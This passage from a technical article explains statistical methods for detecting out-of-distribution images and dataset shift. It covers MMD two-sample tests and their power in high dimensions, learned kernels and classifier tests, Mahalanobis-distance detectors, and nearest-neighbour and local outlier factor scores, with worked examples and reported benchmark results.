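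If the data form well-separated clusters, the gradient inside each cluster hardly depends on the cluster's share of the data. Because this test uses gradients, it may therefore fail to flag a batch with the right kinds of images in the wrong proportions. Nalisnick and colleagues compared their typicality test with both this test and MMD on FashionMNIST.

### The argument that power falls with dimension

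*On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) argues that MMD and related tests lose power as dimension increases, and that many researchers believed otherwise partly because they confused estimating MMD with testing whether it is zero.

Gretton and colleagues had proved a bound on the error in estimating MMD that depends on the batch sizes and the largest value of the kernel, but not on the dimension. With a Gaussian kernel and 1,000 points in each batch, the estimated MMD is within 0.25 of the true value with 95% probability, whether the points have 10 coordinates or 3,072. This bound is too loose to help if the true value is 0.01. Being easy to estimate does not make MMD easy to test. It was natural to assume otherwise, because estimating the mean of a Gaussian is harder than testing whether it is zero.

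The belief also came from experiments that made the problem easier as the dimension grew. Suppose P is a standard Gaussian and Q is the same Gaussian with a shifted mean. In one dimension the shift is 1. In d dimensions it could be (1, 0, ..., 0) or (1, 1, ..., 1), and the test's power depends on which is used. Reddi and colleagues propose keeping the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence fixed as d grows. This divergence is the average of log p(x)/q(x) over draws from P. It measures how much evidence each point provides, on average, about which distribution it came from, and it appears in lower bounds on the error of any test.

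For two Gaussians with identity covariance, the KL divergence is half the squared length of the shift between their means. A shift of (1, 0, ..., 0) gives a divergence of 1/2 in any dimension, while (1, 1, ..., 1) gives d/2 in d dimensions, or 1,536 for a small colour image. Gretton and colleagues tested Gaussians in up to 2,500 dimensions and found that power declined very slowly as the dimension grew. Their paper describes the shifts by Euclidean length, which would have kept the divergence fixed, but Reddi and colleagues learned from personal communication that the experiment used (1, 1, ..., 1). In the appendix to another 2012 paper, Gretton and colleagues used (1, 0, ..., 0), and power fell quickly.

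Reddi and colleagues then ran four simulations in which the alternatives stayed equally hard by their criterion:

- Gaussians with a mean shift of (1, 0, ..., 0) and a Gaussian kernel. Power fell with dimension for every bandwidth from 1 to d, and the median heuristic did best.
- Products of Laplace distributions with the same shift and a Laplace kernel. Power fell again, but bandwidths of d or d² did better than the median heuristic, which gives about √d.
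- Gaussians that differed only in one coordinate, with a variance of 4 in one distribution and 1 in the other. Power fell for every bandwidth.
- A related test of whether two vectors are independent, in which the number of correlated pairs of coordinates stayed at 4 or 8. Power fell here too, and removing the bias of the estimate did not help.

They also calculated what happens to MMD itself. For the shifted Gaussians with unit variance,

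MMD² ≈ ‖shift‖² / [γ² (1 + 2/γ²)^(d/2 + 1)].

With γ = √d, roughly the median heuristic, MMD² is about 1/(e(d + 2)) for a shift of length 1, so it falls like 1/d while the KL divergence stays at 1/2. For d = 3,072, MMD² is about 0.00012 and MMD about 0.011. With narrower kernels, MMD² shrinks exponentially, because points in high dimensions are so far apart that the kernel is close to zero for every pair. For the Gaussians that differ in one variance, MMD² falls like 1/d² even with the median heuristic.

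Reddi and colleagues give simulations and approximations for a few distributions, but no general theorem about power, and they do not claim to have settled the matter. A shrinking MMD doesn't prove that power falls, because the noise in the estimate could shrink equally fast. For example, dividing the kernel by d would also divide MMD² by d, without changing the test.

In the first simulation, however, the noise shrinks more slowly. For those Gaussians, with γ = √d and n points in each batch, the variance formula of Gretton and colleagues gives a standard deviation of about 1/(n√d) when there is no shift. The signal-to-noise ratio is then about n/(2.8√d). With 250 points in each batch, the ratio is 8.8 in 100 dimensions but only 1.6 in 3,072, where a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch the shift about half the time. The batches must grow in proportion to √d to keep the same power.

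This loss is real but milder than the phrase "curse of dimensionality" might suggest, and it depends on the evidence being confined to a few coordinates. Fog changes nearly every pixel in a photograph, so a larger photograph provides more evidence of fog, much as in the (1, 1, ..., 1) case. A small lesion on an X-ray is closer to (1, 0, ..., 0). The tumour experiment above had 12,600 dimensions and 25 samples per batch, and still reached 99% power, presumably because the tissues differed in the activity of many genes.

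The energy distance replaces similarities with Euclidean distances and is equivalent to MMD with a particular kernel. Chakraborty and Zhang (2019) show in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* that, in high dimensions, it detects only differences in the means and in the total variance of the coordinates. This is because nearly all pairs of points are at their typical distance, which depends only on the means and total variances, so little else can affect the average. Chakraborty and Zhang propose a different distance that can also detect differences in the distributions of single coordinates or small groups of coordinates.

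Researchers have more recently looked for better statistics. *Non-asymptotic two-sample kernel testing with the spectrally truncated normalized MMD* (2026) cites proofs that tests based only on mean embeddings are suboptimal in the worst case, meaning that other tests can detect smaller differences with the same amount of data. As a remedy, it studies normalising MMD by the variability of the embedded data. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) gives conditions under which the power of a modified MMD test approaches 1 even as the kernel, the distributions and the space change with the sample size. This result does not rule out a loss of power at a fixed sample size.

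### Kernels learned from the data

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, replace the standard kernel with one that a neural network learns. Gaussian and Laplace kernels depend only on the difference x − y, so they treat every region of the space alike. Suppose P and Q both consist of nine clusters with the same centres, but the clusters are round in P and stretched in various directions in Q. No single bandwidth suits all nine. The learned kernel is

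k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y),

where φ(x) is the network's feature vector for x, and κ and q are Gaussian kernels on the features and on the raw input. The small constant ε keeps the kernel characteristic even if training goes badly.

Liu and colleagues train the kernel to maximise MMD² divided by the standard deviation of its estimate, which for large batches is nearly the same as maximising power. Maximising MMD² alone could scale up the kernel without increasing power. They train on one part of each batch and run the permutation test on the rest with the kernel fixed, because otherwise they would have to retrain it after every shuffle.

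If such a kernel were trained to depend only on the first coordinate, the other 3,071 would no longer affect the test in the shifted-Gaussian example. But training the kernel requires data, which then can't be used for the test.

Learning the kernel greatly increased the test's power on images. Liu and colleagues compared real MNIST digits with digits produced by a generative network, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. With 400 images of each kind in the test, the learned kernel detected the difference 99.6% of the time, compared with 36.3% for a pixel-based Gaussian kernel with its bandwidth optimised for power. With 200 images of each kind, the rates were 55.5% and 18.8%.

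### Classifiers as two-sample tests

A simpler way to learn the difference between two batches is to train a classifier to tell them apart. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, label the points of one batch 0 and the other 1, shuffle them together, train the classifier on one part, and measure its accuracy on the held-out rest. If the distributions are the same, no classifier can do better than chance in expectation, and the number of correct predictions among n held-out points follows a binomial distribution with probability 1/2. With 1,000 held-out images, an accuracy of 52.7% is enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

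If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, the power is approximately

Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and z is 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate. With 1,000 held-out images, a true accuracy of 55% gives a power of 94%, and 53% gives 60%. A more flexible classifier may achieve a larger ε but needs more training data, which leaves a smaller n. The classifier's most confident answers also show which images differ most between the batches.

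Classifier tests do not always beat MMD. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared images of positive and negative facial expressions, with 201 held-out images. The classifier test had a power of 0.997 and the ordinary MMD test 1.00, so the problem was too easy to show a difference between them. The domain classifier in "Failing Loudly", also a test of this kind, almost never detected a shift with ten images.

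Liu and colleagues prove that a test based on a classifier's accuracy is an MMD test, with a kernel that depends only on whether the classifier puts both points in one particular class. The MMD is then the distance between the accuracy and 1/2. This test counts a barely correct answer the same as a very confident one. Comparing the classifier's average output on the two batches is also an MMD test, but it takes confidence into account.

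Liu and colleagues compared all these methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, a later set of 2,031 images that Benjamin Recht and co-workers intended as a new test set for CIFAR-10. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) notes that the CIFAR-10.1 images come from a larger collection called TinyImages. Existing classifiers are substantially less accurate on CIFAR-10.1. Recht and co-workers proposed a shift in the images as the main explanation, but their own test, which was in effect a classifier test, had failed to detect one. Liu and colleagues trained on 1,000 images from each set and tested on 1,031 from each, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

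| Test | Power |
|---|---|
| MMD, Gaussian kernel with optimised bandwidth | 0.316 |
| Classifier, accuracy | 0.452 |
| Classifier, average output | 0.529 |
| Mean embeddings compared at a few optimised points | 0.588 |
| MMD, learned kernel | 0.744 |

The learned kernel did best but still missed the difference about a quarter of the time, with over 1,000 images from each set. By the power formula above, a power of 0.452 with 2,062 held-out images corresponds to a classifier accuracy of only about 51.7%. The two sets are therefore very hard to tell apart from the images alone, even though classifiers lose accuracy on one of them. The X-ray and MNIST experiments, by contrast, showed that harmless shifts can be easy to detect.

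Liu and colleagues also examined where the learned kernel's advantage comes from, and found that on MNIST most of it came from the training objective. With 400 images, a test on the classifier's average output had a power of 0.706. Training this test to maximise power, rather than as an ordinary classifier, raised the power to 0.935. Also using the full learned kernel raised it to 0.996.

### Mixed batches and single images

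MMD is much less sensitive when only part of a batch is OOD. The mean embedding is an average, so if a fraction δ of the images is OOD, the MMD is δ times its value for a fully OOD batch. With 10% OOD images, MMD² is 1% of its full value.

Small batches are especially a problem for learned kernels and classifiers, which need data for training. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* proposes reducing this need by first training on related problems, such as distinguishing two CIFAR-100 classes using 100 images from each. The method requires suitable related problems, and the final test still requires a batch.

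Gretton and colleagues observe that detecting a single outlier is, in a way, a two-sample test in which the second sample contains one point. The unbiased estimate is undefined in this case because it averages the similarity between different points within each sample. The biased estimate can still be computed because it also includes each point's similarity to itself. With a Gaussian kernel, the only term that varies between inputs is −2 times the input's average similarity to the reference images. The score therefore depends only on a crude density estimate, which is unreliable in 3,072 dimensions.

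The permutation test also has only 1,000 possible splits when it compares one new image with 999 reference images, because each split sets one image apart from the rest. If the images are ranked from least to most similar to the rest, the p-value is the new image's rank divided by 1,000. It can be as small as 0.001, but only if the new image is less similar to the rest than every reference image is, which can also happen with a legitimate but rare image.

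The Stein discrepancy has a similar problem. For a single input x and a Gaussian kernel, u(x, x) is the squared length of the gradient s(x) plus a constant. If the model is a standard Gaussian, u(x, x) is lowest at the centre, so the uniformly grey image from the earlier example would count as the most normal image.

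## The Mahalanobis distance, on pixels and on network features

The Mahalanobis distance, which Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis introduced in 1936, scores a single input, whereas the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and kernel tests work on batches of images. It measures how far the input lies from the mean of the training data, relative to how much the data vary in each direction.

### The distance and its threshold

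The squared distance of a point x is

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where μ is the mean of the data and Σ is their covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. The eigenvectors of Σ are perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated, and its eigenvalues λ₁, ..., λ_d are the variances in those directions. If lᵢ is the distance from μ to x along direction i, the formula becomes

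D²(x) = l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + ... + l_d²/λ_d.

The Mahalanobis distance is therefore an ordinary length, measured in standard deviations after rotating the axes to remove correlations.

Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation 0.9. The points (2, 2), where both pixels are bright, and (2, −2), where one is bright and the other dark, are both √8 from the mean. But the variance is 1.9 along the diagonal where the pixels rise together and only 0.1 along the other diagonal. The squared Mahalanobis distance D² is therefore 8/1.9 ≈ 4.2 for (2, 2), which is ordinary, and 8/0.1 = 80 for (2, −2), which is very unusual.

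If the data are Gaussian, the values lᵢ/√λᵢ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. D² is the sum of their squares, so it follows the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. This distribution has mean d and variance 2d, and its upper tail gives a p-value for each input. For d = 2, flagging every point with D² above 5.99 gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. With this threshold, the detector accepts (2, 2) and flags (2, −2).

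### Estimating the covariance

In practice the user must estimate μ and Σ from n training points, and the estimated covariance has no inverse unless n is larger than d. Once their mean is subtracted, n points span at most n − 1 directions. The estimated variance in every other direction is zero, so the formula divides by zero. With 1,000 small colour images, the estimated variance is zero in at least 2,073 of the 3,072 directions.

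Having more images than dimensions makes the estimated covariance matrix invertible but not necessarily accurate. For Gaussian data, the average D² of a new in-distribution point is about d(n − 1)/(n − d − 2) instead of d, because the estimate understates the smallest variances. With the 5,000 training images of one CIFAR-10 class, the average would be about 8,000 instead of 3,072, and the chi-squared threshold of about 3,202 would flag practically every new image. Even with all 50,000 training images, the average would be about 3,270, still above the threshold. Setting the threshold using held-out images is safer.

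Shrinkage makes the estimate more stable by mixing it with a multiple of the identity matrix I. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, uses the Ledoit–Wolf version,

Σ = (1 − α) Σ̂ + α (tr Σ̂ / d) I,

where Σ̂ is the raw estimate, tr Σ̂ / d is the average variance, and the data determine the weight α between 0 and 1. This raises the smallest variances, so that no direction has a variance of zero.

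Outliers in the training data also inflate the estimated covariance, which makes them harder to detect. The numbers 1 to 9 together with an outlier at 50 have a mean of 9.5 and a standard deviation of 14.5, so the outlier is only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean. If the mean and standard deviation are calculated from the other nine numbers alone, the outlier is 16.4 standard deviations away.

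Robust estimates limit this effect. The minimum covariance determinant method, which Peter Rousseeuw proposed in the 1980s, searches for the subset of a given size, usually at least half the data, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, meaning that it fits in the most compact ellipsoid. The method then computes the mean and covariance from that subset and rescales the covariance to compensate for the missing tails. Robust estimates matter most in outlier detection, where the training data are contaminated. They don't help when images are scarce, because the subset must contain more points than dimensions.

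### How a large shift gets lost

Suppose an OOD input differs from the training data by five standard deviations in one coordinate and is ordinary in all the others. The shift adds 25 to D² on average, whatever the dimension d. With d = 10, D² has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the shift about 95% of the time. With d = 3,072, the standard deviation is √6,144, or about 78, and the same test detects the shift only about 9% of the time.

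The test loses power because it adds up all the coordinates. Testing each of the 3,072 coordinates separately, with a Bonferroni correction, would detect the shift about 75% of the time. This works only if the shift is concentrated in a few of them, and a small shift spread across all the coordinates is easier to detect with the sum.

Another disadvantage of raw pixels is that the distance mainly measures texture. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so the directions of smallest variance are fine patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel. Most of the 3,072 directions describe fine detail, and each direction contributes 1 to D² on average. A smooth picture, such as a house number on a plain wall, can therefore lie closer to the mean than a typical training photograph. The mean image itself has a D² of zero, like the grey image in the earlier Gaussian example.

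### One mean per class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied the distance to network features. They computed a mean μ_c for each class and one shared covariance Σ from the differences between each training image's features and its class mean. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

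score(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

where f(x) is the feature vector. Sharing the covariance makes the estimate feasible. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, fewer than the 512 features of the network that Lee and colleagues used, so a separate covariance for each class would have no inverse.

Lee and colleagues justified the Gaussian model by the form of the classifier. If the features of each class are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the quadratic term in f(x) is the same for every class and cancels from the class probabilities, which then have exactly the form of a standard classifier's output layer. From this, they concluded that the features of a trained classifier "might also follow" such a distribution. They also found that assigning each test image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the classifier itself.

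This argument is weaker than it looks, because many other distributions give the same class probabilities. Multiplying every class's density by the same function of f(x) and rescaling leaves those probabilities unchanged. But the common factor affects how unusual an input is, so good classification is little evidence that the distances are meaningful far from the training data.

Lee and colleagues added two refinements. They changed the pixels slightly, as in ODIN, but did so to reduce the distance to the nearest class. They also computed distances at several layers and combined them in a weighted sum. The table shows their results for a network trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

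| Method | SVHN images detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Top class probability | 32.5% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer only | 54.5% | 0.939 |
| With pixel changes | 92.3% | 0.983 |
| With several layers | 91.5% | 0.984 |
| With both | 96.4% | 0.991 |

The distance by itself did worse than ODIN, and the refinements that put it ahead required tuning. Lee and colleagues chose the layer weights and the size of the pixel changes using 1,000 in-distribution images and 1,000 images from the same OOD set as the test images. Because such OOD images might not be available in practice, they repeated the experiments with adversarial images instead. The detection rate for SVHN then fell from 96.4% to 75.8%, and with a network trained on CIFAR-100 it fell from 91.9% to 41.9%. The method still beat ODIN tuned in the same way, but its higher detection rates depended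 heavily on tuning with the kind of image to be detected.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Müller and Hein (2025) report in *Mahalanobis++* that researchers have since switched to using only the features just before the output layer. This version has no layer weights to tune.

### The relative distance for near-OOD inputs

The Mahalanobis distance is less reliable on near-OOD images. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021), it reached an AUROC of only 0.75 at detecting CIFAR-10 images as out-of-distribution for a network trained on CIFAR-100.

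To find out why, they calculated how much each eigenvector of Σ contributed to the distance. The contributions along the 120 directions of greatest variance were larger for OOD images than for in-distribution images. The average contributions along the remaining directions were similar, but they made up a large part of the sum and obscured the difference, much as in the example with 3,072 coordinates.

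Their remedy is the relative Mahalanobis distance,

RMD_c(x) = D²_c(x) − D²₀(x),

where D²_c is the squared distance to class c and D²₀ is the squared distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features, ignoring class labels. The score is again the minimum over classes. Up to constants, it compares the log-density under the nearest class with the log-density under the whole training set.

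The covariance of the single Gaussian equals Σ plus the covariance of the class means. In a direction where all classes have the same mean, the two Gaussians are identical and their contributions cancel. In a direction that separates the classes, the single Gaussian is much wider, so its contribution is smaller and most of D²_c remains. Ren and colleagues checked this with simulated Gaussian data in which the OOD points differed in only one dimension. The relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.831 to 1.

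On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81, about the same as the 0.80 from the classifier's top probability. The gain was larger, from 0.67 to 0.80, for a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) pre-trained on a large image collection but not trained further on CIFAR-100. After further training on CIFAR-100, the ordinary distance reached 0.944 and the relative distance was slightly worse, at 0.931. Ren and colleagues conjecture that the further training makes most features useful for telling the two sets apart, so the relative distance has fewer unhelpful features to cancel. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, also found the largest gains in networks without further training on the in-distribution set.

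The cancellation can also discard useful evidence. If an input is unusual in a direction that has nothing to do with the classes, both distances grow by the same amount, so the relative distance doesn't change. This may explain Müller and Hein's mixed results for a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on ImageNet. On NINCO, an OOD set cleaned by hand to exclude ImageNet's classes, the relative distance reduced the share of missed images from 69.9% to 58.2%. But averaged over five OOD sets, including one of textures, it increased the share from 49.5% to 62.5%.

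Another approach is to adjust the covariance. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that this raised a small network's average near-OOD AUROC from 0.69 to 0.80.

### How Gaussian are the features?

Müller and Hein tested the Gaussian model's two assumptions, that the features of each class are normally distributed and that all classes have the same covariance. They mainly compared two vision transformers that classify ImageNet photographs, SwinV2-B and a network trained with augreg, a recipe that combines image augmentation and regularisation. SwinV2-B was the more accurate classifier, at 87.1% against 84.5%, but at a false-alarm rate of 5% the Mahalanobis distance missed 58.2% of NINCO images with SwinV2-B and 31.3% with the augreg network.

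The lengths of SwinV2-B's feature vectors varied widely within classes and between them. If its 1,024 features were Gaussian, the lengths in each class would be nearly constant, for the same reason that Gaussian samples lie in a thin shell. Plots of the features against a normal distribution also showed much heavier tails. The augreg network's features were close to Gaussian on both checks.

To test whether the classes share a covariance, Müller and Hein measured how much each class's variance differed from the shared variance, averaged over all directions. The mean squared relative difference was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for the augreg network. The square roots of these values show that a class's variance typically differed from the shared one by about 51% in SwinV2-B and 22% in the augreg network.

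In SwinV2-B, short feature vectors had small Mahalanobis distances and long ones had large distances, whether or not the image was OOD. Many OOD images had short vectors and so were not detected. Plain black or single-colour images often produce little activity in a network, and therefore short vectors, which explains why the distance can fail to flag them even though they look easy to detect.

Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before estimating the means and covariance and computing the distance. This brought SwinV2-B's features closer to a Gaussian and reduced the variance discrepancy from 0.26 to 0.12. The share of NINCO images missed fell from 58.2% to 31.3%, and the average across 44 networks fell from 53.8% to 42.9%. Müller and Hein also tested detection on 17 sets of simple synthetic images, counting a failure when the detector missed at least 10% of a set. With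 SwinV2-B, the detector failed on ten sets before normalisation and on none afterwards.

Normalisation made detection worse for the augreg network, raising the share of NINCO images it missed from 31.3% to 35.7%. This fits the explanation, since the network's features were already close to Gaussian and normalisation could improve them little. Janiak and colleagues generalise the method by dividing each feature vector by its length raised to a power β, so that β = 0 gives the ordinary distance and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. The best β varied between networks and datasets. They choose β using only in-distribution data, which typically worked better than fixing it at 0 or 1.

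These results support the view that departures from the Gaussian model cause many of the errors. But normalisation also removes the vector's length from the score, which could help even if the fit did not improve. A better fit can also make detection worse. Using features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix. The model fitted the in-distribution features less and less well, while its AUROC on the OOD set ImageNet-OOD rose steadily.

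A one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues shows how this can happen. Suppose in-distribution data have mean 0, OOD data have mean 2, and both are Gaussian with variance 1. Measuring distance from the true in-distribution mean gives an AUROC of 0.855. Moving the assumed mean far to the left makes the model fit the in-distribution data badly but raises the AUROC to 0.921, because larger values now always score as more unusual. The best score depends on where the OOD data lie, which cannot be learned from any amount of in-distribution data.

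### The objection to classifier features

Li and colleagues conclude from such results that detectors built on classifier features measure the wrong thing. A large distance means that the features are atypical, not that the input came from another distribution. Their experiment with cats and dogs showed that the features may lack the information needed to tell whether it did.

Even when the features contain the information needed to distinguish OOD inputs, the Mahalanobis distance may give it too little weight. Li and colleagues tested four ImageNet networks. They applied principal component analysis to the in-distribution and OOD features together and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the highest AUROC. Computing the distance on these components raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. A real detector could not select components this way, because doing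 so requires the OOD images.

The selection did not generalize to other OOD sets. For one vision transformer, the 32 components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the distance worse at detecting textures and photographs of plants and animals. Other experiments suggest there is no general rule for choosing directions. Ren and colleagues found the useful differences in the directions of greatest variance, whereas Janiak and colleagues found a network whose best results came mainly from the directions of smallest variance. The relative distance is meant to discount irrelevant directions using only in-distribution data, but Li and colleagues found that it gave little or no improvement for vision transformers on ImageNet-OOD.

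Larger networks reduce the problem but don't remove it. Li and colleagues tested a very large vision transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data. Even with its features, the oracle classifier described earlier fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD.

Balachandran, an independent researcher, argues that some apparent failures come from badly built benchmarks. In one test on scanned documents, memos served as the OOD class even though the network had trained on memos and the detector's in-distribution data included them. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.555. After Balachandran retrained the network without memos and removed them from the detector's data, the AUROC rose to 0.937. This mistake cannot explain the dog experiment, where the network had trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks.

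Balachandran's corrected experiments also support Li and colleagues' main point. Across 19 settings, a linear classifier trained with OOD labels separated in-distribution from OOD inputs with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1, and no detector without those labels matched it. The classifier used measurements of how a network's features change when parts of the network are switched off, so the gap in performance is not limited to ordinary features.

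The objection is strongest for a network trained only on a few classes. A network pre-trained on a broad collection can learn features that its final task doesn't require, and the vision transformer in Ren and colleagues' experiment reached an AUROC of 0.944 on a near-OOD pair. But the supposedly new classes may also have appeared in the pre-training data. Li and colleagues used the classifier's top probability as the score and found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose sharply for networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD's images come. A high AUROC on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the network would also detect objects missing from its pre-training data.

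## Nearest-neighbour distance and the local outlier factor

Nearest-neighbour methods store the training points and score a new input by its distance to the closest ones. They don't assume the data has any particular shape, whereas the Mahalanobis distance relies on the training data, or the features of each class, forming a roughly Gaussian cloud.

### The distance to the k-th neighbour

The simplest such score is r_k(x), the distance from x to its k-th nearest training point. With k = 1, a single stray training image can make nearby inputs look normal. A larger k reduces this risk.

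The score is closely related to density. A ball around x with radius r_k(x) contains k of the n training points, a share of k/n. Dividing this share by the volume of the ball gives an estimate of the density at x:

p̂(x) = k / (n · V_d · r_k(x)^d),

where V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The fewer training points there are near x, the larger the ball has to be to hold k of them, and the lower the estimate. Since k, n and V_d are the same for every input, ranking inputs by r_k gives the same order as ranking them by estimated density. With 1,000 points in a plane and k = 10, a distance of 0.1 corresponds to a density of 0.32, and a distance of 0.2 to 0.08.

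The ball grows until it holds enough points, so this method avoids the empty cells that a histogram can have. In high dimensions, however, the density values become meaningless. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball with a 1% larger radius has about 2 × 10¹³ times the volume, so tiny differences in distance cause enormous differences in estimated density. Detectors therefore use the distance instead of the density.

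### The local outlier factor

A single threshold on r_k works badly if the training data are much denser in some regions than in others. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) illustrates this with 400 points in a loose cluster, 100 points in a tight cluster and a lone point just outside the tight one. If the lone point is closer to the tight cluster than the points of the loose cluster are to one another, no distance threshold can flag it without also flagging points in the loose cluster. The paper's local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours.

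In a small example with k = 2, a tight cluster contains the points 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, a loose cluster contains 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140, and the point to be judged is 10. Its second-nearest neighbour is 3, at a distance of 7. Every point in the loose cluster is at least 10 away from its second-nearest neighbour, so a threshold low enough to flag the point at 10 would also flag the whole loose cluster.

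The first step in computing LOF is the reachability distance of a point p from a neighbour o:

reach(p, o) = max{ r_k(o), d(p, o) },

where d(p, o) is the ordinary distance. If p is far from o, this is just the distance between them. If p is very close to o, the formula uses o's own k-th-neighbour distance instead, which smooths out random differences among points that are all close together. In the example, the neighbours of 10 are 4 and 3. The reachability distances are 6 and 7, the same as the ordinary distances.

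The local reachability density of p is 1 divided by the average reachability distance of p from its k neighbours. For the point at 10, the average is 6.5 and the density is 0.154. For the point at 4, whose neighbours are 3 and 2, the reachability distances are 1 and 2, so the density is 1/1.5 = 0.667. The point at 3 has the same density.

LOF is the average density of a point's neighbours divided by the point's own density. For the point at 10, this is 0.667/0.154 = 4.33.

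| Points | Distance to second neighbour | Local reachability density | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight cluster | 1 to 2 | 0.67 to 1 | 0.67 to 1.25 |
| Loose cluster | 10 to 20 | 0.067 to 0.1 | 0.67 to 1.25 |
| The point at 10 | 7 | 0.154 | 4.33 |

The loose cluster is the tight cluster scaled up ten times, and the scale cancels in the LOF ratio, so both clusters have the same LOF values. Any threshold between 1.25 and 4.33 flags only the point at 10.

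Breunig and colleagues prove that points deep inside a cluster of even density have an LOF close to 1. They give no universal threshold, and an LOF of 1.1 can be unusual in one dataset while 2 is ordinary in another. A developer can set the threshold using held-out in-distribution images.

The choice of k determines how small a group of points can be and still count as a cluster. Breunig and colleagues tested a dataset with groups of 10, 35 and 500 points. Points in the group of 10 had high LOFs for k between 10 and 35, and points in the group of 35 had high LOFs only from k = 45. They recommend a k of at least 10, because smaller values can give some points a high LOF even in uniform data. A point's LOF can rise and fall as k increases, so they compute it for a range of k values and take the maximum.

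Duplicates are another difficulty. If a training image has at least k exact copies, its average reachability distance is zero and its density is infinite. Breunig and colleagues suggest counting only neighbours at distinct positions. This doesn't help with near-duplicates, such as successive frames of a video, which can make an ordinary image nearby look like an outlier.

Breunig and colleagues applied LOF to television snapshots, describing each by a colour histogram of 64 numbers. They found clusters, including one of pictures from a tennis match, and outliers they considered reasonable, with LOF values of up to 7. The example illustrated LOF, but they did not measure its accuracy, and the histograms had far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values.

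### The concentration of distances

Both scores work only if some training points are clearly closer to the input than others. Kevin Beyer and co-workers proved in 1999 that this can fail in high dimensions. If the spread of the distances becomes negligible compared with their average as the dimension grows, the nearest and farthest of a fixed number of points end up almost equally far away.

The standard Gaussian meets this condition. The difference between two independent draws has a variance of 2 in each coordinate, so their squared distance averages 2d. For d = 3,072, two draws are typically √6,144 ≈ 78 apart, with a standard deviation of only about 1. Among 50,000 training points, the nearest to a typical new draw would be about 75 away and the farthest about 82. In two dimensions, the nearest would be about 0.01 away and the farthest more than 5.

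The uniformly grey image from the earlier Gaussian example is an even worse case. It lies at the centre of the distribution, only about 55 from the samples, while the samples lie about 78 from one another. It therefore has closer neighbours than any genuine sample does, and r_k ranks it as the most normal image of all. LOF doesn't flag it either, because the reachability distance replaces 55 with the neighbours' own k-th-neighbour distances, which are in the mid-70s, giving an LOF of about 1.

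Arthur Zimek, Erich Schubert and Hans-Peter Kriegel argued in a 2012 survey that the main problem is irrelevant dimensions, not the concentration of distances by itself. They added that dimensions in which an outlier differs from other points can make it easier to find.

The Gaussian example supports them. Suppose an OOD input is shifted by 0.3 standard deviations in each of the 3,072 coordinates. Its average distance from the training data rises from about 78.4 to 80.1. That is an increase of about 3.5 standard deviations, because the average distances of in-distribution inputs have a standard deviation of only about 0.5. If the data had only ten dimensions, the same shift in each coordinate would increase the average distance by 0.2 standard deviations.

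By contrast, in 3,072 dimensions, the input from the Mahalanobis example that is shifted by five standard deviations in a single coordinate has a distance only about a third of a standard deviation above average. The input shifted in every coordinate is easy to detect, even though its distances are just as concentrated.

Distances concentrate less in real images, because correlated pixels behave like fewer dimensions. But much of the variation in pixels is irrelevant to what an image shows, which is another reason to search for neighbours among network features instead.

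### Neighbours in network features

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) applied the k-th-neighbour distance to the features just before a classifier's output layer. Their method computes a feature vector for every training image once, divides each vector by its length and stores the result. For a new image, it divides the feature vector by its length and uses the distance to the k-th closest stored vector as the score. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet, and set the threshold using only in-distribution images.

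These features still have 512 or 2,048 dimensions, but distances between them concentrate less than in the Gaussian example. Training groups images by class, so an in-distribution image is usually much closer to many images from its own class than to images from other classes.

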